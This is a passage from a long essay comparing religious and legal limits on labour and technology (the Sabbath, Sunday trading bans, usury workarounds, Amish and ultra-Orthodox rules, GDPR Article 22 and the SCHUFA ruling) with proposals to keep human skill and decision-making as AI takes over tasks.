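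A century later, the Roman general Pompey exploited a gap in this exception. In 63 BCE two brothers, Hyrcanus and Aristobulus, were fighting over who would rule Judea. One faction let Pompey into Jerusalem, and Aristobulus's supporters held out in the Temple. To bring up battering rams, the Romans had to fill a ditch, which the geographer Strabo put at 60 feet deep and 250 feet wide, and raise an earth bank. According to book 14 of Josephus's *Antiquities*, Jewish law at the time let people resist an attack on the Sabbath but not interfere with an enemy who was doing anything else. So on Sabbaths the Romans stopped attacking and only built up the bank and moved their siege engines forward, ready for the next day. When they broke through, about 12,000 Jews and very few Romans died.

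In *The Wars of the Jews*, Josephus writes that the Romans would not have succeeded if Pompey hadn't used the Sabbaths in this way. He was writing more than a century later and wanted readers to admire the defenders' piety. He also blames the disaster on the quarrel between the brothers. The Sabbath probably made the siege easier for the Romans, but nobody can say whether it decided the outcome.

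Josephus's claim is at least plausible, even though the restriction covered only one day in seven. If the defenders could wreck or block as much as the Romans built on each of the other six days, all the Romans' progress would come on the Sabbath, and they would need only enough Sabbaths to finish. The earlier calculation about clinics assumed that breaking a limit on 5% of renewals was worth 5% of the full advantage. That is fair when the protected decisions are a random sample, but a rival who can choose when or where to act may gain far more from a limit that covers few decisions.

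The Sabbath remained dangerous even with permission to fight back. Between the revolt and Pompey's siege, according to Josephus, another Ptolemy took the Galilean city of Asochis by force on a Sabbath and carried off about 10,000 slaves.

Later rabbis revised the exception. In the Talmud (Eruvin 45a), the third-century rabbi Rav rules that Jews may not go out with weapons against non-Jews besieging a Jewish town on the Sabbath. According to All Daf's *Zichru Daf Simanim*, this ban applies only if the attackers want property, and the townspeople may take up arms if their lives are threatened. In a border town, they may do so even if the attackers have come for straw and stubble.

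The usual explanation of the border-town rule is that losing such a town would open up the rest of the country. The rabbis were concerned with what the enemy could do next, whatever the straw was worth. People deciding which tasks to withhold from AI could reason the same way. Routine renewals may look trivial, but if junior doctors learn to notice trouble by doing them, giving them to AI makes the next task easier to hand over.

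Powerful neighbours can also choose to respect a limit. About twenty years after Pompey's siege, the Roman governor Dolabella exempted Jews from military service because they could not bear arms or travel on the Sabbath. In his decree, included in Posen Library's *Jews' Rights and Allowances*, he wrote that earlier governors had done the same. The exemption made the Sabbath much less dangerous to keep, but it depended on Rome's goodwill.

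### Machines that work through the Sabbath

Jewish law has long let machines run on the Sabbath, provided that nobody manages the process that day and onlookers won't think a Jew is doing the work. Nevins gives the examples of a water mill set grinding on Friday and a trench that keeps watering a field. Timers and elevators that follow a fixed schedule fit the same pattern. Delegating to machines has therefore been one way people keep the Sabbath.

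Nevins, a rabbi in the Conservative movement, considered what changes when the machine can recognise people, take spoken requests and plan its own actions. His responsum (a formal answer to a question of Jewish law) passed the movement's law committee by 18 votes to 0 in June 2019. It permits people to arrange a service before the Sabbath if everyone understands that they did so in advance and if it doesn't undermine the experience of the day. They should not ask a smart machine to do forbidden work during the Sabbath except for a reason such as illness, frailty, a threat to human dignity or a commandment that needs performing that day. They also may not use these allowances to order something for after the Sabbath.

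Nevins classes a spoken request to a machine as a breach of *shvut*, the outer layer of Sabbath restrictions. Typing the request would break the core ban on writing. In one precedent, a traveller is still on the road with his purse when the Sabbath begins. He may hand it to a non-Jewish companion. If he has none, he should tie it to a donkey rather than give it to a child, because a child, unlike a donkey, is a person. Nevins infers that using a machine should be even less of a problem under Sabbath law.

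He also reasons that an autonomous machine gathers its own information and designs its own course of action, so the person who speaks to it causes the work only in part. The person's breach therefore becomes less serious as the machine decides more for itself. That is sensible for a rule about human rest, but it makes the rule poorly suited to protecting against gradual disempowerment, because the rule becomes more lenient as people give up more of the decision.

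In March 2026, a widely shared post on X asked whether a Jew may leave an AI agent running over the Sabbath if the last prompt was on Friday afternoon. For *Can Jews run AI on Shabbat?*, Axios asked Nevins and Dani Pattiz, a Reform rabbinical student. Pattiz thought this was allowed, since religious Jews already set appliances in advance, though she doesn't use generative AI herself. Nevins acknowledged the argument that machines don't have to rest. The objection was that Jews sometimes avoid a permitted act to keep the spirit of the law, or because it looks like a forbidden one. For example, Ashkenazi Jews traditionally avoid rice at Passover because medieval rabbis worried that wheat might be mixed in.

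Appearance matters more with an agent than with a mill, because an agent that emails clients under its owner's name on Saturday morning gives them good reason to think she is working.

The ban on managing the process could lead people to give AI agents more authority. Suppose an accountant leaves an agent reconciling a client's books on Friday afternoon. If the agent stops to ask for approval, the work waits until Saturday night, because answering would mean managing it. She therefore has a reason to give the agent wider permissions than she would on a Tuesday, and the Sabbath could become the 25 hours of the week when she has the least authority over her business. To protect human decisions, the Sabbath would have to restrict people's reliance on the machine as well as their own labour.

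### Proposals for a rest from AI

Trevor Sutton, a scholar of technology, comes close to proposing this in *Agentic AI Isn't Laborsaving If You Don't Know How to Sabbath* (Christianity Today, 2026). He wants people to let their AI agents rest, for the people's benefit rather than the agents'. He points out that the Sabbath command covers servants and animals, so the Israelites could not rest while others did forced labour for them. He worries about restlessness, because someone whose agents never stop may never feel that enough work is done.

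Sutton supports this with the history of labour-saving devices. He writes that dishwashers and washing machines raised expectations of housework instead of freeing time, and that the average American married couple does almost as many hours of paid work a week as in the 1880s. The second point is weaker evidence than it seems, because a couple's total can stay level while husbands work less and wives do more paid work. Even if he is right about the past, it doesn't follow that switching agents off for a day would make people less restless.

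In Religion News Service's *Faith's answer to AI* (2025), Michael DeLashmutt, an Episcopal priest and seminary dean, argues that under the present economic system efficiency leads to firings instead of leisure, and that the wealth AI produces is already becoming concentrated among a few people. He offers the Sabbath as a picture of a different economy, built around rest and worship. He doesn't propose a day without AI, and by his own argument such a day would not be enough, since it wouldn't change who owns the machines.

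The filmmaker Tiffany Shlain gives a more practical example in *24/6* (2019), which describes how her family turns off its screens from Friday evening to Saturday evening every week. Her case for the practice rests largely on her family's experience. A day without screens removes most casual use of AI, but an agent in a data centre can keep working while its owner's screens are off, so the family would also have to pause any agents working on its behalf.

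All these proposals owe something to Abraham Joshua Heschel, the Jewish theologian whose book *The Sabbath* (1951) describes the day as a sanctuary made of time. Heschel wanted people to be independent of technology for one day a week, not to give it up. He held that the other days exist for the sake of the Sabbath, and rejected the idea that its purpose is to help people work better afterwards. Someone who agrees with him has a reason to keep the day even if it never makes anyone more skilled or productive. But a government that adopted an AI-free day to protect skills would have reason to drop it once it found a cheaper way to protect them.

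### What a regular interval without AI would preserve

The proposals describe a day of rest, whereas keeping doctors able to do their jobs requires a day of work without AI.

| During the interval | People | AI | What it could preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent left running over the Sabbath | Rest | Works | Rest |
| Sutton's rest for agents | Rest | Stops | Rest, and some independence from AI |
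| Working day without AI | Work | Stops | Skill, a current human baseline, and evidence that people can manage |

The claim that a working day without AI preserves skill rests mostly on argument. People keep abilities by using them, so regular practice should help, but nobody knows how much is enough. The Polish colonoscopy study gives a reason for doubt, because the doctors' detection rate fell in the examinations they still did without AI. If AI caused the fall, occasional unaided work wasn't enough to prevent it. A fixed day might do better if doctors treated it as serious practice, but nobody has shown that it would.

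People could also plan around a fixed day, much as Pompey did. Suppose the hypothetical state with a million renewals a year bars AI from renewals every Wednesday. If requests arrived evenly and patients couldn't move them, doctors would decide about 143,000 renewals a year without AI and make roughly 860 extra errors. But few patients need their tablets on a particular Wednesday. Clinics could obey the rule by letting the software process requests on Tuesday night, as a farmer obeys the Sabbath by opening an irrigation channel on Friday. If they did this for 80% of the requests, doctors would decide fewer than 29,000 renewals a year, or 2.9% of the total.

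The random 5% of renewals that doctors alone would decide is harder to avoid than a fixed AI-free day, because nobody knows in advance which renewals it will include. But a fixed day is much easier for patients, staff and inspectors to see. A state could combine the two by randomly assigning renewals to the AI-free day when patients first register.

An interval in which people work without AI would also show whether they can still manage. If a clinic can't get through a Wednesday without it, its managers find out before an outage or a faulty update. But a clinic can postpone difficult cases for a day and clear the backlog on Thursday, so a one-day test wouldn't show much about whether the clinic could manage for three months, which is closer to what reversing a handover would require. Longer intervals would be a better test but would cost more.

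The Sabbath's long history is some evidence that a community can keep up this sort of discipline even when it requires real sacrifice. But Sabbath-keepers believed God had commanded it, and they had a shared day, shared rituals and neighbours who would notice a breach. An office that adopted an AI-free Wednesday would start with almost none of this.

An interval without AI could also let people reconsider a handover, since a week of doing the work themselves might remind doctors what the software misses. But a Sabbath ends by itself, so everyone would go back to the software without having decided anything. Utah's agreement, by contrast, expires unless somebody chooses to renew it. A clinic could likewise resume using AI only after its doctors had compared their unaided decisions with the system's and voted to continue. A weekly vote would soon become a formality, so a yearly one would probably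 work better.

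## How religious limits on trade and technology fared in competitive economies

A shopkeeper who keeps the Sabbath gives up Saturday's sales while the shop across the street stays open. Christian countries long protected most of their shopkeepers from this loss by requiring nearly all shops to close on Sunday. Sunday laws, religious bans on interest, and the technology rules of the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews have all faced commercial pressure for generations. Some of these limits held, others disappeared, and the ban on interest survived mostly in name.

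### Sunday closing laws

Suppose ten similar shops in a town each sell $60,000 of goods a week, keep a quarter of that after paying for the goods, and close on Sundays. Customers would do a tenth of their shopping on Sundays if they could, but they wouldn't spend more overall. The first shop to open on Sunday takes all $60,000 of that trade. Even after losing $6,000 of its weekday sales and paying $1,000 for extra staff, it is $12,500 a week better off, while each rival is $1,500 worse off. The other shops then have a reason to open too. Even the last to open gains, because it recovers $1,500 of lost profit for $1,000 in wages. Once all ten are open, each sells as much as it did before but spends $1,000 a week more on staff.

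A law that closes all shops on the same day gets them out of a prisoner's dilemma. It helps customers less, because they lose a convenient day to shop, and it is hardest on people who already rest on a different day. In *Braunfeld v. Brown* (1961), Orthodox Jewish merchants in Philadelphia challenged a Pennsylvania law that closed their clothing and furniture shops on Sundays. They already closed on Saturdays, so the law left them one fewer trading day than their Christian competitors, and one of them expected to lose his business.

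The US Supreme Court upheld the law. Chief Justice Earl Warren reasoned that it forbade no religious practice and only made one more expensive. He also worried that exempt shops would have less competition on Sundays, which might tempt other owners to claim a Saturday Sabbath. Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting, thought the law forced a cruel choice between faith and economic survival. Justice William Brennan pointed out that 21 of the 34 jurisdictions with general Sunday bans exempted people like Braunfeld, so an exemption was evidently workable.

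MIT News' *The cost of repealing blue laws* traces the push to repeal these limits on Sunday trade, in favour of commerce, to the 1960s. *The Church vs the Mall* (Gruber and Hungerman, 2008) used the repeals to study what the laws had protected. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Maybe 'blue laws' weren't so bad*, which summarised an earlier version of the paper, religious attendance fell by about 5% after a state repealed its law, about 15% of weekly churchgoers stopped going every week, and religious giving fell by 13%. Religiosity wasn't already falling before repeal, and giving to non-religious organisations did not fall comparably, so a general decline in community life is a less likely explanation.

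Drinking and drug use also rose, but only among people who were initially religious, and the gap in heavy drinking between religious and non-religious people narrowed by about half. The two economists later found, with the political scientist Alan Gerber, that voter turnout fell by about one percentage point after repeal.

After repeal, churchgoers could still attend, but they had more to do on Sunday, and some drifted away from a practice they had valued. This affected voting, which nobody had in mind when they argued about shop hours. Doctors might likewise renew fewer prescriptions themselves if a state still allowed them to but no longer required it. Most churchgoers kept attending, however, so the law had supported the habit only at the margin.

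Poland introduced a Sunday trading ban in 2018, after a campaign by the Solidarity trade union and the Catholic Church. Shops could open on two Sundays a month from March 2018, one a month in 2019, and seven a year from 2020 (Business Standard, *Poland adopts gradual ban on Sunday shopping*). Exceptions include fuel stations, florists, newsagents, cafes and postal services (Euronews, 2024). Convenience-store chains began handling parcels to count as post offices, until parliament required such shops to earn more than 40% of their revenue from postal work. Owners may still serve customers themselves, which keeps many franchised stores open.

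The parties that took power in Poland in December 2023 had promised to end or loosen the Sunday trading ban. Their bill for two trading Sundays a month passed its first reading in June 2024 and then waited in committee, according to 4liberty.eu's *Sunday Shopping*, an article by opponents of the ban. Later that year, parliament approved a law that made Christmas Eve a day off and added one trading Sunday in December (Notes from Poland, 2024). The calendar on nakordoni.eu lists eight trading Sundays for 2026, so the ban appears to be still in force, with one more trading Sunday than in 2020.

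Hungary imposed a similar ban in 2015 but soon abandoned it when the government faced a referendum on it, RetailDetail noted. Both laws applied to all large shops at once, so competition between shops can't explain the different outcomes. A limit that solves the prisoner's dilemma still needs enough voters to support it, and in Poland a trade union had organised some of those supporters.

### Lending without interest

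The Hebrew Bible forbids Israelites to charge each other interest and cancels debts every seventh year. As that year approached, people with money stopped lending it. The Mishnah credits the sage Hillel, who taught around the end of the first century BCE, with the prozbul, a declaration by which a lender hands his debts to a court. Because the seventh-year rule cancels only debts between individuals, he can still collect them afterwards. The prozbul got around the cancellation, but it helped the poor borrowers the rule was meant to protect, who had been unable to get loans.

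Jewish lenders later dealt with the ban on interest through a partnership contract, the *heter iska*, which took its standard form in Poland around the end of the sixteenth century. Suppose an investor gives a trader $10,000. Half counts as an interest-free loan, and the other half as the investor's stake in the business. The trader owes the investor a share of the profits, but he may pay an agreed $500 a year instead of swearing to how much he made. In an ordinary year, this works like a 5% loan. If the business fails and the trader can prove it, usually with witnesses, the investor bears part of the loss.

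Israeli banks lend under contracts of this kind, and the ban no longer keeps observant Jews out of debt. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, found that 41% of the ultra-Orthodox have a mortgage and 36% have other loans, compared with 29% and 28% of other Jews. Community funds called *gemachs* still follow the original ideal and lend without interest. Nobody has to use them for ordinary credit, so they don't need to match what banks offer.

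The medieval Church forbade Christians to profit from a loan, and in 1179 the Third Lateran Council denied open usurers communion and Christian burial. Merchants still needed credit, and one way they got it was the triple contract. An investor might put 1,000 florins into a merchant's partnership, expecting a profit of about 12% a year. He gave up 4 points of that profit to insure his capital, then sold the remaining, uncertain 8% for a guaranteed 5%. The Church allowed partnership, insurance and sale contracts, but together the three paid him 50 florins a year without risk, the same as a loan at 5%. The theologian Johann Eck defended the arrangement in a public debate at Bologna in 1515, and Pope Sixtus V condemned it in 1586.

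Someone could split a medical decision into steps in the same way. One program collects patients' records, another picks out the patients who need attention, a third drafts the renewal, and the doctor signs. A regulator who approved each step separately might never notice that the doctor had stopped deciding. The remedy is to judge the combined result, as Sixtus V did, although he acted late and some theologians kept defending the contract.

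Defenders of the triple contract could fairly argue that the usury ban existed largely to protect desperate people from exploitation, and that a merchant financing a cargo of wool wasn't desperate. Workarounds like this can show that a rule covers too much. The prozbul is easier to defend, partly because a religious authority introduced it openly and for a stated reason, whereas the triple contract spread among people who made money from it.

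### How the Amish decide about machines

The Amish adopt technology selectively. Each church district, usually a few dozen families, keeps its own *Ordnung*, a mostly unwritten set of rules that members affirm before communion twice a year. The district chooses its leaders by lot from its own members, and they consider how a device would affect families and neighbours. Many districts forbid owning a car, because cars would scatter people who now live close enough to visit by buggy, but let members pay an outsider to drive them. Many keep telephones out of the house but allow one in a shared booth at the end of the lane. A farmer may run a workshop on compressed air or a diesel engine but refuse a connection to the public grid.

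These rules don't fit neatly into either type of rule for AI. The district considers evidence, often after a few members have begun using a device, so it isn't refusing on principle. But it gives little weight to how well the device works. A car is faster than a horse, and the district objects to it for that reason. Once the district decides, the rule binds all its members however much cars improve. Applying this approach to AI would mean judging a system by how many people would still be able to do the work.

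Workarounds do less damage to the Amish ban on owning cars than to religious limits on finance. Amish families may hire a driver, but this costs money and takes planning, so they travel by car far less than they would if they owned one. The rule still serves its purpose because the permitted alternative is inconvenient.

According to *Population Growth*, from Elizabethtown College's Young Center, 85% or more of Amish young people typically join the church, and the number of districts grew from 200 in 1951 to 3,115 in 2025. The number grew about 3.8% a year, doubling roughly every 19 years. Hardly any of this growth comes from converts. Penn State researchers found only 154 converts in the past 70 or 80 years.

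Amish growth comes from births. With about five children per couple and 85% of them staying, each generation is a little more than twice the size of the one before. Leaving aside people who never marry, retention would have to fall to about 40% before the Amish began to shrink. So a group can fall behind its neighbours in income and technology and still grow faster. The earlier calculation about clinics left out this kind of growth because clinics don't grow through births.

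Stricter groups seem to keep more of their members. MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups* gave defection rates of less than 6% among more traditional families and about half among the children of the most progressive. This suggests that relaxing a limit to keep people happy can lead more of them to leave, but the groups also differ in other ways. Traditional Amish tend to live in more secluded places, and a progressive family's children can move to a church that permits cars without changing much else. Leaving is also harder after baptism, because many districts shun members who break their vows.

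### Ultra-Orthodox limits on the internet and AI

Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Jews have tried to restrict internet use, which is much harder to see than a car. In 2012, about 40,000 Haredi men filled a New York baseball stadium to hear rabbis denounce the internet. Keene recounts in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* that the leaders first wanted a total ban but settled for filters and phones without browsers. Online selling has since become central to the communities' economy, because men can trade anonymously and women can work from home.

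In Israel, Cahaner and Malach's report gives survey figures for adults aged 20 and over who use the internet.

| Years | Ultra-Orthodox | Other Jews |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 28% | 70% |
| 2012–13 | 43% | 78% |
| 2016–17 | 43% | 88% |
| 2018–19 | 54% | 90% |
| 2021–22 | 68% | 94% |
| 2023–24 | 69% | 94% |

Internet use among ultra-Orthodox Jews hardly changed for about four years while it kept rising among other Jews, then rose by 25 percentage points over the next five years, which included the pandemic. During the first period, a supporter of the limit could reasonably have thought that use had levelled off. The ultra-Orthodox now use the internet at about the rate other Jews did fifteen years earlier. A separate telephone survey of 795 ultra-Orthodox Jews, publicised by the Internet Society, found that around 80% used the internet, and more than a third of respondents said they most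 often went online on a workplace computer.

These percentages count internet users, so someone who checks email through a strict filter counts the same as someone who watches films all evening. The figures therefore understate how much the limit still restricts what people do online.

Rabbis began to rule against AI within months of ChatGPT's release. In June 2023, 25 prominent Haredi rabbis forbade AI chat "even if it is necessary for business" (date from Sapir; translation from Israel365 News, *25 major rabbis rule it’s forbidden to use AI*). In February 2026, the leaders of the Gur Hasidim, one of the larger Hasidic groups, banned any conversation with an AI system, including for work (Israel National News, *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence*, 2026, and the outlet's fuller report). They allowed tools that only produce an output, such as an image, under the supervision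 of a dedicated centre.

Gur's rule, which separates conversation from output, is easier to apply than a rule against "harmful" use, but other groups have set different limits. Israel National News reported that the Karlin-Stolin Hasidim barred teenagers from using AI on their own and let adults look up specific, necessary information. A family that finds its own group's rule too strict can point to equally devout neighbours who follow a looser one.

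The older limits worked by keeping devices out of the home. Israel National News reported that the leader of the Satmar Hasidim told followers this no longer works, because people can reach AI even from an approved phone, and ordered them to report anyone who uses it. For *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend*, Spiriton (2026) tested a computer in Bnei Brak with a strict religious filter. Within a few minutes, the AI model was discussing subjects the filter was supposed to block. A man from a conservative community told Spiriton that several friends had dropped their stricter filters because the filtering interfered with their work. Anyone who did so without installing a looser filter ended up with less protection than the looser one would have given.

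The rabbis' worry is close to the worry about gradual disempowerment, since people who ask a machine their questions stop needing the person who used to answer them. But a limit that protects the influence of a community's leaders can reduce its members' control over their own lives. Spiriton also interviewed a 21-year-old who left a Hasidic community and had used AI to think about work and relationships and to plan how to tell her parents. Losing access would have given her less influence over what happened to her. Anyone who proposes limiting delegation to preserve human influence has to ask whose influence the limit would preserve.

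### Exemptions for individual workers

People who can't persuade everyone else to adopt a limit can ask to keep it themselves. US law requires employers to accommodate workers' religious practices unless this would cause "undue hardship", which courts from 1977 commonly took to mean anything more than a trivial cost. Gerald Groff, an evangelical Christian who delivered mail in Pennsylvania, refused to work on Sundays after the Postal Service began Sunday deliveries for Amazon, and eventually resigned. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously set a stricter standard, requiring an employer to show that an accommodation would bring substantial increased costs in relation to the conduct of its particular business, and sent Groff's case back to the lower courts.

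The historian Elizabeth Stice has proposed this kind of protection against AI in Front Porch Republic's *The Exemption Option*. She wants believers to be able to refuse some uses of AI in businesses, schools and government services, and suggests they write a short statement of belief saying which uses they accept. She argues that people who like AI would benefit too, because an exemption would remind everyone that adopting a technology is a choice.

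Under the *Groff* test, such exemptions would protect workers less as AI improves, because accommodating someone who refuses to use it would cost more. Suppose a nurse who costs a clinic $50 an hour prepares 15,000 renewals a year. She would prepare 20 an hour with software and 15 without it, so her refusal adds 250 hours of work a year, or $12,500. If better software lets her colleagues prepare 60 an hour, her refusal adds 750 hours, or $37,500. A hospital chain might have to absorb that, while a small clinic could probably show substantial increased costs.

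Warren's worry about false claims applies less here than it did in *Braunfeld*. A shop that could open on Sunday while others had to close gained customers, but a nurse who works without software is slower than her colleagues, so she has little reason to fake an objection. Exempt workers would also keep their skills, which could be valuable if a clinic ever needed to take the work back from the software. But they would be few and self-selected, so their results would be a poor baseline for comparing human performance with the software's. An exemption also lets a worker refuse to use the software, but the clinic can still delegate the decision to it.

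### Why some limits lasted

| Limit | Cost of keeping it | Who enforces it | Exit | Main workaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday closing | Small for a shop if its rivals also close | The state, on nearly all shops | Repeal by voters | Exempt kinds of shop |
| Ban on interest | Very high if people obey it literally | Religious courts and clergy | Dealing with lenders outside the faith | Partnership and sale contracts |
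| Amish technology rules | Lower output and less convenience | Neighbours in a small district | Declining baptism, or leaving and being shunned | Hired drivers, shared telephones |
| Ultra-Orthodox internet limits | High for people who work online | Schools, rabbis and family | Quietly removing the filter, or leaving | Weak filters, AI by phone |
| Individual exemption | Rises as AI improves | Courts, against the employer | Changing one's mind | Giving the work to someone else |

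Which limits failed depended partly on how easily others could see a violation, not only on how much people gave up to keep them. The Amish give up a great deal, but their neighbours can see a car from the road. Ultra-Orthodox communities also have strong social pressure and make leaving hard, but their members can break the internet rule without leaving or being noticed, because nobody can see what a man types into a workplace computer. Delegation to AI is closer to the Ultra-Orthodox case, because a doctor's signature looks the same whether the doctor or an AI made the decision.

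The Amish also found work in which refusing technology is less of a disadvantage, such as furniture-making, where some customers pay more for pieces made without it. Merchants under the interest ban had no such option, because trade on any scale needs credit, so they and the clergy devised contracts to work around the ban.

These communities are also a biased sample, because the ones that failed are harder to notice. If a hundred groups adopted strict rules and ten lasted two centuries, those ten would probably all have firm discipline and loyal children, but many of the other ninety might have had them at the start too. Some of the missing evidence comes from American Quakers, who in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries had a Discipline that resembled the Amish *Ordnung*. *The Retention of Young People by the Quakers and the Amish* describes how, as young people left during the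 nineteenth century, communities either relaxed the Discipline to keep their members or refused and died out. Even the conservative communities that survived modified it.

A group that limits its use of technology can also survive more easily inside a larger economy than as a separate one. Amish families sell to outsiders, ride in their cars and rely on the country's army. Most Amish children leave school after the eighth grade, so the community produces practically no doctors, and its members go to hospitals whose staff trained outside it. A country that wanted to keep people able to do medical work without AI would have to train them itself and pay for this from an economy that had given up some of what AI could produce.

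## Legal limits on automated decisions about people

Unlike a church district, a government can impose a limit on every bank and employer in its territory. The European Union has restricted automated decisions about people since a 1995 directive. The current rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since 2018.

### What Article 22 forbids

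Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives two examples: a website that automatically refuses a credit application, and recruiting software that rejects applicants with no human involved.

Article 22 is a fixed limit, although it has exceptions, because it doesn't depend on accuracy. A lender can't avoid it by proving that its software predicts defaults better than its staff do. The legal guide *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* connects the rule with human dignity, because the rule protects people from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". Leo XIV gives a similar reason for reserving moral judgments to people.

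Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists three exceptions that allow a company to fully automate a decision: automation is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person expressly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises automation must contain its own safeguards. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or religion, also need explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law.

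Competition can increase automation through Article 22's consent exception. If a bank offers a loan decision from software in 30 seconds or from a loan officer in ten days, most customers will sensibly choose the software, and the bank will need fewer loan officers. Each customer consents only to an automated decision on their own loan, but together their choices can leave the bank with hardly anyone who can judge a loan. Customers keep their right to human intervention, though the person who intervenes may be badly out of practice. Article 22 protects individuals from certain automated decisions but doesn't require organizations to keep people who can make those decisions themselves.

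The word "solely" leaves a wider gap. If an employee approves each recommendation with a click, the decision is arguably no longer based solely on automated processing. An officer who handles 400 applications in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is hardly enough time to think. On a literal reading, that bank owes its customers none of Article 22's safeguards. European regulators rejected this reading in 2017 guidance and called for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. But courts don't have to follow such guidance, and the EU's highest court first interpreted Article 22 only in December 2023, as Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out.

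National data-protection authorities enforce the rule and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. People can complain to the authority, and can go to court if it rejects their complaint.

### The SCHUFA case

A woman identified in court papers as OQ failed to get a loan after the lender received a negative report on her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some of it as incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but treated the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the decisions. When the data-protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, she appealed, and the court in Wiesbaden asked the EU's Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

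In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score counts as a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR where the score "plays a determining role" in whether a bank grants a loan. Article 22 applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to cover calculating a score. For the effects, it relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

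The judges worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, any company could avoid Article 22 by having another company do the scoring. SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't give her one because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. Merchants had used the triple contract to evade a rule in much the same way, and the judges, like Sixtus V, looked at the combined result.

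The Court also described Article 22 as "a prohibition in principle", which companies must respect even if nobody invokes it. This matters because few people will fight as long as OQ did. She first complained in October 2018, and the ruling five years later didn't settle her case. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to establish whether scores had determined the refusal, whether an exception applied and whether SCHUFA met its conditions. The German court already had serious doubts about the exception, because German law regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

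Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* took the judgment to mean that human involvement doesn't help a bank whose staff follow the score almost every time. That is roughly the practical effect, but the Court reached it by treating the credit agency, rather than the bank, as making the decision. It did not rule on how much thought an employee must give to a score. The case therefore offers only indirect guidance to a bank that runs its own software and has its own staff sign the results.

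The Court gave no figure for "almost all", and the rate of agreement depends on which cases are counted. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants have low scores, and staff lend to ten of them anyway but follow the score in every other case. Staff then agree with the software in 99% of all cases but in 95% of cases with a low score. The Court's reasoning suggests using the second figure. The doctors in Utah's prescription pilot, who held back on about one in eleven recommendations, would be harder to classify.

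If the test is how often people follow the score, a more accurate score is more likely to count as a decision, because careful staff have fewer reasons to depart from it. Article 22 could therefore cover more systems as the performance gap between AI and people grows, whereas most fixed limits come under more pressure to shrink. A bank could also get around the test by lending to a random 5% of low-scoring applicants to show that the score wasn't decisive, without anyone exercising more judgment.

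### Britain's move from a ban to permission

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with four articles, 22A to 22D, in the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The official copy from January 2026 still marked the new articles as awaiting a start date, but Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* now lists the old article as repealed in the UK.

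Under the new text, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This closes much of the gap that "solely" left, because a careless click isn't meaningful involvement. But the consequences are milder for ordinary personal data, because a company may fully automate a significant decision without one of the three exceptions. It must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest the result, and give them access to a human.

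Tighter rules remain for sensitive data. A company may fully automate a decision that uses it only if the person has explicitly consented, or if a contract or the law makes the decision necessary and there is also a substantial public interest.

The change matters most for people who don't challenge decisions. Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 applications a year and a human review takes half an hour. Reviewing every refusal would take about 30 full-time officers. If staff review only the refusals that people challenge, and 3% of people do, one officer is enough. The difference from EU law is smaller than this example suggests, because a European lender that relies on the contract or consent exception also has to provide human review only on request.

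A British minister can also decide, by regulations that both Houses of Parliament must approve, which cases count as meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to require that reviewers have enough time and information, or could yield to pressure from lenders and accept much less. Either change would take less debate than a new Act, which is a weakness if the limit is meant to reassure people about the future.

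### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed its own revision as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. A paper by the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, reproduces the wording. The proposal replaces the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule that a company "may" base a decision solely on automated processing, but "only where" one of the same three exceptions applies.

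Read strictly, "only where" still forbids all other cases. The contract exception would change more, because it would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". At present, a customer can argue that automation isn't necessary for a loan contract because a loan officer could decide, and the Commission's wording would remove that argument. The preamble would add only that a company choosing between equally effective automated systems should use the less intrusive one.

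However, the present wording also becomes weaker over time. As banks lose the staff who can assess loans, they can more easily claim that automation is necessary, so the necessity test gives the remaining human decision-makers less protection.

The Commission's case was economic. According to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR*, the Commission wants to cut companies' administrative burden by at least 25%, and that of smaller firms by 35%. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the claimed saving at €5 billion by 2029. These figures cover far more than Article 22, so they don't measure what this limit costs European business.

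In June 2026, eleven business federations argued that legal ambiguity could undermine both compliance and innovation as companies use more AI in decisions. In their joint statement, *Stop the Council Compromise on Digital Omnibus!* (2026), published by the Czech industry confederation SPCR, they wrote that an explicit authorisation would match "how modern services operate". They wanted to keep the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision. Clearer law would help honest companies, but the appeal to modern practice is weaker, because a limit doesn't restrain automation if lawmakers adjust it to fit as automation spreads.

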